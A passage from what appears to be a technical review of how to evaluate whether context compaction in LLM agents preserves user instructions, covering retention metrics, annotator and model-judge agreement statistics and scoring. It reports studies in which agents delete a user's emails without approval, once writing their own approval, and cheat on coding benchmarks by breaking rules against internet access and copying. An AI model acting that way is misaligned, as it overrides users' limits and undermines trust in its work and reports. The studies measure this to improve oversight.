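ConstraintRot tests a single decision, while Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, modelled on Summer Yue's case, follows an agent through a long job. The inbox held 460 emails, mostly from the public Enron archive, totalling about 157,000 tokens, well over the 100,000 that triggered compaction. The user asked for deletion suggestions and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent, gpt-oss-120b, had a tool that deleted emails immediately, without a separate approval step. A scripted user kept telling it to continue but never approved a deletion.

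| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions were not fully independent. The agent worked through the inbox 20 times up to the point of compaction, and the researchers continued each run five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going." Because the zero in the first row comes from 20 separate runs, the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent.

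The before-and-after comparison also reflects more than the effect of compaction, because an agent that has read most of an inbox has more reason to start deleting than one that has just begun. The last two rows make a cleaner comparison, because both start from the same summaries and mailbox state. Restating the instruction in the user's first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with a deletion by more than half.

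It didn't prevent every failure. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

Restoring the rule had eliminated violations in Chen's test. That test used different models and summaries, but it also gave agents fewer chances to fail. Chen's agents made one tool call, while a single deletion anywhere in a long session counted as a failure for the inbox agent. If an agent that knows the rule breaks it at 0.3 percent of steps, the chance of at least one violation in 50 steps is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰, or 14 percent. Violation rates from tests of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

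### Effective retention

Live sessions are slow to run, so CONPACT, Wang and colleagues' main test suite, mostly measures compliance by having the model choose between two answers. In one question, the user has asked for metric measurements, and the model chooses between giving Mount Everest's height in metres and giving it in feet.

A model that knows nothing about the instruction will choose the right answer about half the time, so raw compliance makes a compactor look much better than it is. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

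effective retention = (compliance after compaction − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is compliance when the model sees the full history without the instruction. The ceiling is compliance when the instruction comes directly between the summary and the question. A result of 1 means compaction preserved the instruction's whole effect on behaviour, and 0 means it preserved none.

Suppose the model complies 54 percent of the time after compaction, with a baseline of 48 percent and a ceiling of 98 percent. Effective retention is:

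(54 − 48) / (98 − 48) = 0.12

Compaction has preserved about an eighth of the difference that the instructions could make, even though the raw score suggests that the agent respects just over half of them.

The formula has a simple interpretation. If a share r of summaries keep the instruction, and the model then complies at the ceiling rate in those cases and at the baseline rate in the rest, effective retention equals r. Comparing it with retention in the text shows how far reality departs from those assumptions. These are results for agent sessions, where the baseline was 46.1 percent:

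| Compactor | Retention in the text | Raw compliance | Effective retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 48.4% | 4.6% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0% | 50.1% | 7.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 58.5% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 60.7% | 27.8% |

LLMLingua-2 kept none of the instructions but had an effective retention of 7.5 percent. Shortening the history may have changed how the model guessed, or the 7.5 percent may be noise. Either way, an effective retention of a few percent is not evidence that a compactor preserved anything.

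With the Pi prompt, effective retention was lower than retention in the text, so some instructions that survived had little influence. Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini's summaries of research sessions kept 98 percent of the instructions, but compliance was 85.7 percent, compared with 99 percent when the instruction came right before the question.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the two-option format distorted their results. For six of the instructions, they let the model write its own reply or call a tool. On these instructions, compliance after compaction was 31.8 percent with free responses and 49.3 percent with two options, so the format inflated raw compliance. Effective retention was 5.5 percent with free responses and 11.2 percent with two options. The judge couldn't classify some of the free responses, and depending on how those are counted, effective retention could be anywhere from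 −9.4 to 8.5 percent. The results from both formats suggest that little of the instructions' effect remained.

Measuring effective retention requires a baseline, which isn't always available. For the 126 constraints that came from real GitHub reports, raw compliance after compaction was 80 to 86 percent, although no compactor had retained more than 28.6 percent of them. LLMLingua-2 retained 0.8 percent and still scored 80.2 percent on compliance. The wrong answers to these questions may have been unappealing. In one, the wrong answer added an unrequested change to how a program logged its errors. The researchers couldn't measure the baseline because the agents had worked under these constraints, and the constraints' influence remained in the history even with the original sentence removed. A compliance rate of 80 percent could therefore mean that the summaries had preserved most of the constraints'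 effect or none of it.

### Lost rules that change nothing

The best-known negative result comes from Santos-Grueiro's experiment with five models. There were no unsafe actions in 90 runs, although an unsafe tool was available in every run.

The result is weaker evidence than 90 runs would normally provide, because the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of them. Zero violations in 20 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14 percent. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the policy in every run, so the agents never entirely lost it. In 21 of the 90 runs, the agent's output was malformed or invalid, which prevented an unsafe action but did not show good judgment.

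The final request was also neutral, telling the agent to finish the job, whereas Chen's requests were for the prohibited thing itself. Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggests that this difference matters. In a document-sharing task where the policy was missing, agents broke it in 4 of 24 runs with a neutral final request and in 7 of 24 with one that conflicted with the policy. When the policy was visible, they broke it in none of the 24 runs with either request. These numbers are small, and a similar cloud task showed even fewer violations, but they fit the view that losing a rule has little effect until something pushes the agent towards breaking it.

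Benchmark scores can also fail to show that a summary has lost an instruction. Salle and colleagues set the harness to compact the history at different lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. More frequent compaction did not measurably change how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks. Yet on ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks in this comparison, the agents' summaries lost the rules against cheating.

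ProgramBench scores a submission by the share of tests it passes, and a copied program can pass tests too. Salle and colleagues therefore calculated a second, rule-aware score for ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models. They gave a score of zero to any run that broke the rules. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the task average however many compactions a run had. The rule-aware score was 0.03 below that average in runs with no compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more.

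That pattern is consistent with lost rules leading to cheating, but it doesn't establish the cause. Runs with more compactions are longer, which gives an agent more time to break a rule. The counts are also small, with at most three violations per model in each group of runs.

The timing of the cheating gives a more direct test. An agent that breaks a rule before its first compaction can't have done so because a summary omitted the rule. The table covers the runs on two ProgramBench tasks in which Salle and colleagues could locate the first violation:

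| When the agent first broke a rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first compaction | 10 runs | 1 run | 0 runs |
| Later, when the latest summary lacked the rule | 1 run | 9 runs | 6 runs |
| Later, when the latest summary kept the rule | 0 runs | 0 runs | 3 runs |
| Unclear | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Compaction explains almost none of Opus's cheating, which usually began within about 30 steps in runs of about 1,400. The paper's main text has the same conclusion for all the runs, but the table doesn't support it for the GPT models. Across their 21 violating runs, these models broke only one rule before the first compaction.

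Most of the GPT models' violations came after a summary that lacked the rule, but so did most of their work, because their summaries nearly always left out some of the rules. It is fairer to compare what happened after each compaction in runs with no earlier violation. Agents broke the ban on internet access after 23 of the 1,309 summaries that lacked it (1.8 percent) and after 3 of the 351 that kept it (0.9 percent). No agent broke either of the other two rules in these runs. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

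The real coding sessions from SWE-chat are similarly inconclusive, with violation rates of 29 percent for dropped constraints and 19 percent for preserved ones. Those totals include product requirements, which agents can fail to meet for many reasons besides a lost instruction. Among instructions about how to work and limits on what to touch, agents violated 4 of the 13 dropped constraints that came up again (31 percent) and 4 of the 38 preserved ones (11 percent). This comparison is more relevant, but it rests on only eight violations.

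These results are consistent with Chen's. Chen chose rules that models often break unless told to follow them, then asked for the prohibited action every time, which is a good way to test whether a missing rule can change behaviour. In ordinary work, situations where the rule applies may be rare and the agent may have other reasons to comply, so the effect is smaller and takes far more runs to detect.

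### Rules that are present but not followed

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context, so some of the violations seen in behavioural tests after compaction would have happened with the full history too.

Wang and colleagues measured this by leaving histories of about 100,000 tokens uncompacted, with the instruction in the first user message. The table shows three models' compliance on the two-option questions. The summaries in the third column all came from gpt-oss-120b.

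| Model answering | Full history, no instruction | Full history, with the instruction | Summary | Summary, instruction restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |

For Qwen3 and Gemma, an instruction at the start of the full history had almost no effect. Both complied more often with the summary, even though it kept only 18.5 percent of the instructions. A rule in a short summary is closer to the question and surrounded by less other text. An evaluator who assumed that these models followed the full history perfectly would blame compaction for their failures, even though compaction slightly reduced them. All three models are open and two are fairly small, so stronger models may use a long history better.

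A rule can also lose its influence gradually. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in 4,416 runs with 12 models and no compaction. The paper calls prohibitions "omission constraints" and requirements to do something "commission constraints". The agent first read a file with three formatting requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five formatting prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. It then investigated a simulated server fault. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

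Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73 percent of reports at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so a monitor that checked only for that number would have missed the decline.

Gamage attributes the decline mainly to attention, arguing that the rules have less influence as more text accumulates after them. Gamage also acknowledges another explanation, which the experiment can't rule out. Each time the model includes the incident number, it leaves itself an example to follow. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such reminder, and each time the model slips and uses them, it leaves an example of the wrong behaviour.

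The title generalizes well beyond these results. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the models, and the main finding concerns one rule in one of them. Mistral nearly always followed the bans on using the first person and the word "however", though its compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100 to 53 percent. Qwen 3.5 became much worse at avoiding bullet points, but it also ended its reports with a required tag less than half the time. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout. The rules were also arbitrary matters of style, and Gamage didn't test whether compliance with a ban on revealing passwords would fall in the same way.

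The finding still matters for compaction because it shows that preserving a rule's text may not be enough to keep the agent following it. A summary that repeats "do not delete anything until I confirm" could score perfectly on retention while the agent attends less and less to the ban as new work accumulates. Testing the agent immediately after compaction would miss this, since the summary is still close to the end of the context.

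### Combining the two measures

Sampling the agent's next action can show the effect of a summary without running the whole session. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) freezes a session at a point where the agent has to decide what to do, gives it different versions of the history, and samples 24 next actions for each. The versions include the full history, the latest summary, and the previous summary followed by the newer history word for word. Recent events still influenced the agent's next action when they were summarized, but less than when the agent saw the original text. Replacing the history with a summary also made agents worse at producing the required form of output.

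For the inbox agent, an evaluator could compare how many of the 24 actions are deletions when the summary includes the ban and when it omits it. This takes much less compute than running 24 full sessions, but it covers only one step. It can also miss rare deletions. If the agent would delete 5 percent of the time, 24 samples would contain no deletions 29 percent of the time.

The laboratory inbox shows how much the choice of measure affects the result. These are the 100 sessions after compaction, without the reminder:

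| | Agent deleted nothing | Agent deleted mail |
|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the instruction | 23 | 2 |
| Summary lost the instruction | 47 | 28 |

An evaluator would count 75 failures from the summaries alone and 30 from the agent's actions alone. The difference comes mainly from the 47 sessions in which the summary lost the instruction but the agent deleted nothing. Someone reading only the summaries couldn't tell that these sessions ended harmlessly. Someone watching only the agent would miss that it was working without the instruction and might have deleted mail if the session had continued or the user had worded the next message differently.

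A better compactor wouldn't have prevented the deletions in the two top-right sessions, because the instruction was already in the summary. Preventing them would have required an agent that follows instructions more reliably or a deletion tool that requires approval. People choosing between compactors can learn most of what they need from the summaries, since a lost instruction is a compactor failure whether or not the agent then does something harmful. But before giving an agent access to a real inbox, they also need to watch that agent work with the tools it will have and for as long as it will run.

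## Getting annotators and model judges to agree

A retention rate depends on many decisions about whether a summary still contains a given statement, and two careful readers can decide differently. They can disagree about which statements the history contains, or about what happened to a statement they both listed. Splitting the work into an inventory stage and a labelling stage separates these two kinds of disagreement.

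### Inventory first, labels afterwards

In the inventory stage, an annotator reads the full history and lists the binding statements without seeing the summary. Someone who reads the summary first tends to search the history for the things it mentions, and can miss what it omits. Writing the list first also stops the annotator from deciding later that a missing rule was too minor to include.

Each statement gets the record described earlier, with a quotation from the history. Salle and colleagues required their annotating model to give the user's exact words and the message number. Anyone can then check that a listed statement is real, but the quotations don't help find statements the annotator missed.

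A history of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, or roughly five hours of reading. A practical shortcut is to read every user message and agent reply but only search the tool output for facts that bear on a rule, though this will miss some of them.

The annotator also decides at this stage which statements are no longer in force, because the evidence for that is in the history. An annotator who had already seen the summary might excuse a missing rule as expired. Expired statements stay on the list but don't count towards retention.

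In the labelling stage, the annotator, preferably a different person from the one in the previous stage, sees the inventory and the summary but not the history. The agent will have only the summary, and an annotator who remembers the history can fill the summary's gaps without noticing. For example, someone who has read the user's messages knows that "awaiting confirmation" refers to the deletions, but the agent can't know that. The inventory also reveals some of this context, so the annotator has to ask what a reader would conclude from the summary alone. Hiding which compactor wrote the summary also helps.

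The annotator can choose a label by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

| Question | Label |
|---|---|
| Had the statement ended before the compaction? (Answered in the inventory stage) | No longer in force |
| Would a reader of the summary be unable to recover any form of the statement? | Lost |
| Does the summary attach it to the wrong person, object, action or condition? | Misbound |
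| Does the summary's version permit something the original forbade, or no longer require something it required? | Weakened |
| None of the above | Kept |

Annotators answer the question about misbinding before the one about weakening because a misbound rule usually permits something the original forbade. In the opposite order, they would label nearly every misbound rule as weakened. If the summary makes a rule stricter than the original, they label it as kept and add a note.

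Model judges need the same questions as annotators, plus some extra instructions. For ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues told their judge to search every section of the summary, because agents put rules in different places. They also told it to ignore the agent's behaviour, so a summary that repeats the ban on internet access has kept the rule even if it then reports a download.

### A disputed label in the inbox session

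Suppose a compactor writes a better summary of the inbox session than the earlier one: "Goal: clear the inbox. Do not delete anything until the user confirms. 412 messages sorted. Copy Dana on the reply to the landlord, now drafted. Unsubscribing from newsletters is fine. Next: ask about the 230 promotional messages, send the reply, list unpaid invoices."

The inventory has five entries, two of them for the newsletter sentence. Two annotators label them separately:

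| Statement | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Do not delete anything until the user confirms | Kept | Kept |
| Copy Dana on every reply to the landlord | Kept | Weakened |
| The agent may unsubscribe from newsletters | Kept | Kept |
| Do not unsubscribe from the school's newsletter | Lost | Lost |
| Send the list of unpaid invoices by Friday | Weakened | Weakened |

Annotators A and B agree that the invoice promise is weaker, since the summary keeps the task but not the deadline. They disagree about copying Dana. Annotator A reasons that only one reply is waiting and Dana will get a copy of it. Annotator B points out that the landlord may write again, and nothing in the summary would make the agent copy Dana on the next reply.

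Annotator B is right on the question about weakening, because the original covers every reply and the summary covers only one. Annotator A was judging whether the change was likely to matter, which belongs in the estimate of expected harm.

If only statements labelled "kept" count as retained, retention is 60 percent by A's labels and 40 percent by B's. If the annotators had judged only whether each statement survived in some form, both would have said yes for four of the five.

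The evaluator should calculate agreement from the original labels, before the annotators discuss them, as Zerhoudi and colleagues did. The evaluator can then add the decision about Dana to the guidelines as a general rule, such as "an instruction narrowed to one occasion is weakened", so the next pair of annotators doesn't have to argue about it.

### How closely people and judges have agreed

Four of the 2026 studies report how often two readers gave the same label:

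| Study | Who labelled | Choice of labels | Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Two people | Preserved or lost | 80 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Same sample | Two people | Four labels, including "weakened" | 80 | 85% | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues | A person and GPT-5.4 | Retained or not | 50 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Same study | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Retained or not | 1,985 | 98.5% | 0.93 |
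| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | A person and Claude Sonnet 5 | Each of three rules stated or not | 110 summaries | About 94% | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Same study, SWE-chat | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Preserved or dropped | 269 | 89% | 0.68 |
| Chen | Three model judges, in pairs | Survived or dropped | 81 | 62–83% | Not given |

Zerhoudi and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on about 12 of the 80 cases when choosing among four labels, but on only about 3 when choosing between "preserved" and "lost". Evidently, people can tell whether a rule is still there more easily than they can judge how badly it has been damaged. The kappa of 0.45 given earlier was for a different task, sorting text into five types of knowledge.

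The annotators' consensus matched the automatic key-token test in 79 percent of cases. Most of the mismatches were weakened rules that the test had passed, and how much they mattered depended on the compaction method:

| Method | Rules preserved, automatic test | Rules preserved, people |
|---|---|---|
| TypeCompact (the researchers' own, which copies rules word for word) | 91% | 86% |
| Dropping items full of common words | 71% | 41% |
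| Keeping the end of the text | 65% | 50% |
| Keeping the start of the text | 64% | 41% |

Dropping items full of common words ranked second on the automatic test but tied for last according to the annotators. With 100 labelled cases across all the methods, this reversal could be due to chance, but it shows why an evaluator can't assume that labelling errors cancel out when comparing compactors.

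The ProgramBench judge was also too lenient, even though its prompt instructed it to assume that a rule was missing. An author labelled the 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge marked a rule as kept and the author marked it as dropped, so the reported losses on ProgramBench are probably slightly too low. Agreement was highest on the internet ban (kappa 0.96) and lowest on the requirement to write an original implementation (0.80), perhaps because a description of the work can hint at originality without requiring it.

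In the SWE-chat sessions, the loss rate was 19 percent by Sonnet's labels and 24.5 percent by Sol's. Both judges marked 43 of the 269 constraints as dropped, Sol alone marked another 22, and Sonnet alone marked another 8. If at least one judge was right about each constraint, the true loss rate is between 16 and 27 percent. A person could narrow that range by reading only the 30 disputed constraints.

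Wang and colleagues' judge did best, agreeing with a person on all 50 cases. The person didn't see the judge's verdicts, and the sample contained 25 cases of each verdict. But the task was easier than most, because planted instructions are explicit and have known wording. A somewhat weakened instruction could count as retained, so the result doesn't show whether the judge could tell intact instructions from weakened ones.

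Chen's evidence is the weakest of the four. One of the three judges labelled every history "dropped", and Chen sensibly treats it as uninformative. By majority vote, 63 of the 81 histories had lost the rule, so a judge that always answered "dropped" would match the majority 78 percent of the time. This makes agreement of 62 to 83 percent hard to interpret. The constant judge also meant that a rule could count as surviving only if both of the other judges labelled it that way. A simple keyword check matched Chen's original judge in 83 percent of cases, and Chen acknowledges that human labels would strengthen the result.

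### Agreement statistics when losses are rare

Raw agreement becomes less informative as one label becomes rarer. A good compactor may lose only a few statements in a hundred. Two annotators who marked every statement as kept would then agree perfectly but find none of the losses.

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 statements:

| | B: lost | B: not lost |
|---|---|---|
| A: lost | 10 | 15 |
| A: not lost | 15 | 960 |

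They agree on 970 statements, or 97 percent. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Each annotator labels 2.5 percent of items "lost", so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.025² + 0.975² = 0.95125. With observed agreement of 0.97, kappa is (0.97 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) = 0.38.

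A more direct measure is positive agreement, which covers only the cases that at least one annotator marked as lost:

positive agreement = 2 × both / (A's total + B's total) = 20 / 50 = 0.40

When one annotator marks a statement as lost, the other agrees 40 percent of the time. That figure is more useful than the 97 percent for judging whether these annotators can find losses.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' results show the same effect. Their annotators agreed on 96 percent of the survival labels, with a kappa of 0.92. A person and a model agreed on whether an item was a rule 95 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.79. The survival labels were split almost evenly, while the reported figures imply that only about 14 percent of the items were rules.

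Kappa can fall below zero when labels are very rare. If two annotators each mark five statements out of 1,000, with no overlap, they agree 99 percent of the time but kappa is −0.005. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, found near-zero and negative kappas between model judges and people despite high raw agreement. It attributes most of these low scores to the rarity of the violations. Rarity explains how kappa can be low when agreement is high, but the judges and people still disagreed about some of the few violations, which are the most important cases for a safety evaluation to get right.

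The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a coefficient that avoids this behaviour. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is:

Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

AC1's estimate of chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases marked as lost. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, this estimate can never exceed 0.5. In the example it is 2 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.04875, so AC1 is (0.97 − 0.04875) / (1 − 0.04875) ≈ 0.97.

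Critics object that AC1 can be high even when the annotators' labels are unrelated. Suppose each annotator independently marked 25 of the 1,000 statements at random. They would agree on about 95.1 percent of the statements, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.95. AC1 therefore barely separates random labelling from the annotators in the table, while positive agreement separates them easily because it is 0.025 for random labelling and 0.40 for the annotators.

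Verbal scales can make this worse. On one widely used scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Its creators acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1. The simplest solution is to publish the four counts in the table so readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

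Evaluators can also choose a sample in which both labels are common. Salle and colleagues did this for ProgramBench by selecting summaries by model, position in the run and the number of rules the judge marked as missing. This sample tests the judge on more of the difficult cases, but the resulting kappa applies only to that mix of summaries.

### Judge errors when almost nothing survives

When retention is very low, the rare label is "kept", and a few false positives can make up much of the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship, here applied to retention:

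measured retention = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The true retention is θ. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of kept statements that it marks as kept, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of lost statements that it marks as lost.

In CONPACT's chat histories, the compactors kept an average of 1.1 percent of the instructions. A judge might mark every kept instruction correctly but also mark 2 percent of the lost ones as kept. If 1.1 percent is the true rate, the measured rate would then be 0.011 + 0.02 × 0.989, or 3.1 percent, nearly three times as high.

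A check on 50 balanced cases, 25 of them with lost instructions, would probably not reveal a 2 percent error rate on lost instructions. A judge with that rate would get all 25 right 60 percent of the time (0.98²⁵). Even a judge with an 11 percent error rate would make no errors about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect score on the 25 cases rules out only rates above 11 percent. This limit is approximate for Wang and colleagues' sample because they selected the cases by the judge's verdicts.

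A balanced sample can also make the judge look more reliable than it will be in use. The hypothetical judge would have a kappa of 0.98 on a sample with equal numbers of kept and lost instructions, but 0.52 on the chats, where nearly all the instructions are lost.

Wang and colleagues' main results are better evidence of their judge's reliability than the check on 50 cases. When gpt-oss-120b summarized the chats with the Pi prompt, the judge marked none of the 750 planted instructions as retained. With a false-positive rate of 2 percent, it would have marked about 15. Its false-positive rate on those summaries is unlikely to be above 0.4 percent. Another judge or a less explicit kind of instruction would need its own test.

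An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend rearranging the formula:

θ = (measured retention + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.031 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 1 − 1) = 0.011, the true rate. If the judge also missed 5 percent of the kept statements, it would overstate retention when the true rate was below 29 percent and understate it above that. A compactor with a true retention of 81 percent would score 77 percent. Good and bad compactors would therefore look more alike than they are.

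The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the evaluator estimated the specificity at 0.96 instead of 0.98, the formula would give a retention of about −1 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. They suggest labelling a few retained and a few lost statements before deciding where more labels would help most. When retention is very low, more labels nearly always help most among the lost statements.

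Estimating a 2 percent error rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 labelled losses. With so few positives, it is easier to have a person read every summary that the judge marks as retaining the instruction. In 750 trials, the hypothetical judge would mark about 23 summaries this way, of which 8 would be right and 15 wrong. The person should also read a sample of the others, in case the judge missed some that kept the instruction.

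### Statements missing from the inventory

Even perfect agreement on labels can't make up for a statement missing from the inventory. This problem arises with real histories rather than planted instructions.

SWE-Natural, Wang and colleagues' set of 126 constraints from GitHub reports, shows where the gaps can arise. After the keyword search had picked out candidate paragraphs, the remaining steps were careful:

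1. GPT-5.6 Terra read each candidate twice, in separate sessions, and copied out any constraint.
2. Where the two readings differed, a third session decided.
3. A script checked that the extracted text appeared word for word in the paragraph.
4. The researchers checked the extracted constraints by hand.

These steps can remove a false constraint but can't recover a real one from a paragraph that the keyword filter rejected. For example, the filter might miss "The staging server is shared with another team", which is a good reason not to restart the server. An evaluator can estimate such losses by reading a random sample of the rejected paragraphs. In an invented example, if the filter rejected 10,000 paragraphs and 2 of 200 sampled contained a constraint, it would have missed about 100 paragraphs with constraints.

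Models that read for meaning do better but still miss rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues had a person relabel 200 items that a small model had classified. The model had found 88 percent of the items the person considered rules, and the person agreed with 77 percent of the items it had marked as rules. Both figures are rough because the sample contained fewer than about 30 rules.

These gaps are especially hard to see when the compactor and the evaluator rely on the same classifier. TypeCompact copies every item its classifier labels as a rule, and it retained 100 percent of the rules when it cut agents' configurations to half their length. But that test also used the classifier's labels to define the rules, so it didn't count the loss of any rule the classifier had missed. The researchers acknowledge that the result "holds by construction". In a separate test of 200 medical scenarios, where the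 correct answer didn't depend on the classifier, TypeCompact lost the relevant rule in nine, each time because the classifier had missed it.

Two independent inventories of the same history allow an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The formula is:

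estimated total = A's items × B's items / items both found

If annotator A lists 20 statements, annotator B lists 18, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. Together they listed 23, so about one is missing from both lists.

The estimate assumes that B is no more likely to find a statement if A found it. That is rarely true, because explicit rules are easier for everyone to spot than implicit ones. Suppose a history has 20 explicit rules, which each annotator finds 90 percent of the time, and 10 implicit ones, which each finds 20 percent of the time. On average, each annotator lists 20 rules, with 16.6 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 24 instead of the true 30. The annotators would conclude that together they had missed about one rule, when they had missed six or seven, nearly all of them implicit.

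The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. It will be more useful if the annotators have different weaknesses, such as a person and a model, because two sessions of the same model are likely to overlook the same things.

Labelling can also reveal that the summary mentions a genuine rule missing from the inventory. Adding such rules to the inventory raises retention, because the summary kept every rule found this way, while any overlooked rules that it lost would remain uncounted. If the inventory had five statements and the summary kept two, adding a third survivor would raise retention from 40 to 50 percent. It is better to leave the score unchanged and report how many such rules appeared, as a sign of how incomplete the inventory is.

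## Turning annotated losses into a score

Once annotators have labelled every statement in an inventory, an evaluator still has to turn the labels into a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can decide which compactor looks better. Suppose a history contains 20 binding statements, and a summary of it loses three of them:

| Kind of statement | In the inventory | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirements | 12 | 12 | 0 |
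| Preferences | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Prohibitions | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Here are four ways to score that summary:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retention | 17/20 | 85% |
| Prohibition retention | 2/4 | 50% |
| Retention with prohibitions weighted tenfold | (12 + 3 + 20)/(12 + 4 + 40) | 62.5% |
| Any critical loss | Did the summary lose a prohibition? | Yes |

Plain retention requires no judgment about importance, and anyone can recalculate it from the labels, but it depends heavily on the mix of statements. In the SWE-chat sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, summaries kept about 94 percent of feature requirements and 64 percent of conduct instructions. A compactor with these rates would score 91 percent on histories with nine feature requirements for every conduct instruction, and 67 percent if that ratio were reversed.

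Prohibition retention avoids this problem and is closer to what users worry about. But most histories contain few prohibitions, so the estimate is often imprecise. If a summary keeps two of four, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 15 to 85 percent, using the Wilson method, as Salle and colleagues do. A developer could also get a perfect score with a compactor that copied every prohibition and discarded every promise.

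Weighting keeps all the statements in one score, but the result is hard to interpret. If each prohibition counts w times as much as any other statement, the score for this summary is:

weighted retention = (15 + 2w)/(16 + 4w)

This gives 69 percent for w = 5 and 52 percent for w = 100. The score cannot fall below 50 percent, however serious the losses, because the summary kept half of the prohibitions.

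Adding up the weights of the lost statements gives a clearer score. With tenfold weights, the total here is 1 + 2 × 10 = 21. If the history had another 100 feature requirements and the summary kept them all, the total would still be 21, but weighted retention would rise to 87 percent even though the agent would be missing the same two prohibitions. The total is also closer to the formula for expected harm, which applies to each omission separately. However, histories with more statements tend to have higher totals, so evaluators can use totals to compare compactors only on the same histories.

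### Who sets the weights

The factor of ten is arbitrary, but evaluators often don't need an exact weight. Suppose a rival compactor loses only five feature requirements. Its plain retention is worse, at 75 percent against 85. Its lost weight is 5 against 1 + 2w, where w is the weight of a prohibition relative to a feature requirement, so the rival is better whenever w is more than 2. People who disagree about whether a deletion ban is worth five features or fifty would still choose the same compactor. Publishing the break-even weight of 2 is therefore more useful than defending a particular value of w.

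When the exact weights matter, a written rubric helps people and models grade severity consistently. Fox and colleagues wrote one for clinical facts, and two clinicians, one of whom had no part in the study, used it to regrade a total of 32 findings. Their grades matched the existing ones on 25 findings and were within one grade on the rest.

A single grade can still change the result a lot. If an annotator gave one of the two lost prohibitions a weight of 1 instead of 10, weighted retention would rise from 62.5 to 74.5 percent. Fox and colleagues also found that models graded facts as more severe with the rubric than without it. Whoever writes the rubric therefore strongly influences the weights, even if someone else does the grading.

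Zerhoudi and colleagues weight each item by its source, multiplying the probability that it is a constraint by 1.5 for the system prompt, 1.25 for the developer, 1 for the user, 0.75 for a tool and 0.6 for retrieved text. These weights make sense for deciding which text an agent should trust, since it shouldn't have to obey a stranger's email. They would be a poor measure of harm, because a user's ban on deleting email would get a lower weight than a developer's ban on emoji.

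The best people to set the weights are those a violation would harm, usually the user or the organization running the agent. They should set them before anyone has seen the summaries, because a developer who sets the weights afterwards can nearly always find some that favour their own compactor.

### Flagging any critical loss

The case for a simple flag is that some losses can't be offset. If an agent deletes an inbox because its summary omitted the ban on deletion, the twelve feature requirements that the summary kept don't make up for the loss.

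However, the flag depends on how many critical statements a history contains. If a compactor keeps each one with 95 percent probability, independently of the others, it will lose at least one in 19 percent of histories with four critical statements and in 64 percent of histories with twenty. The flag is also the same whether the compactor loses one prohibition or all four, so evaluators should also report how many it lost.

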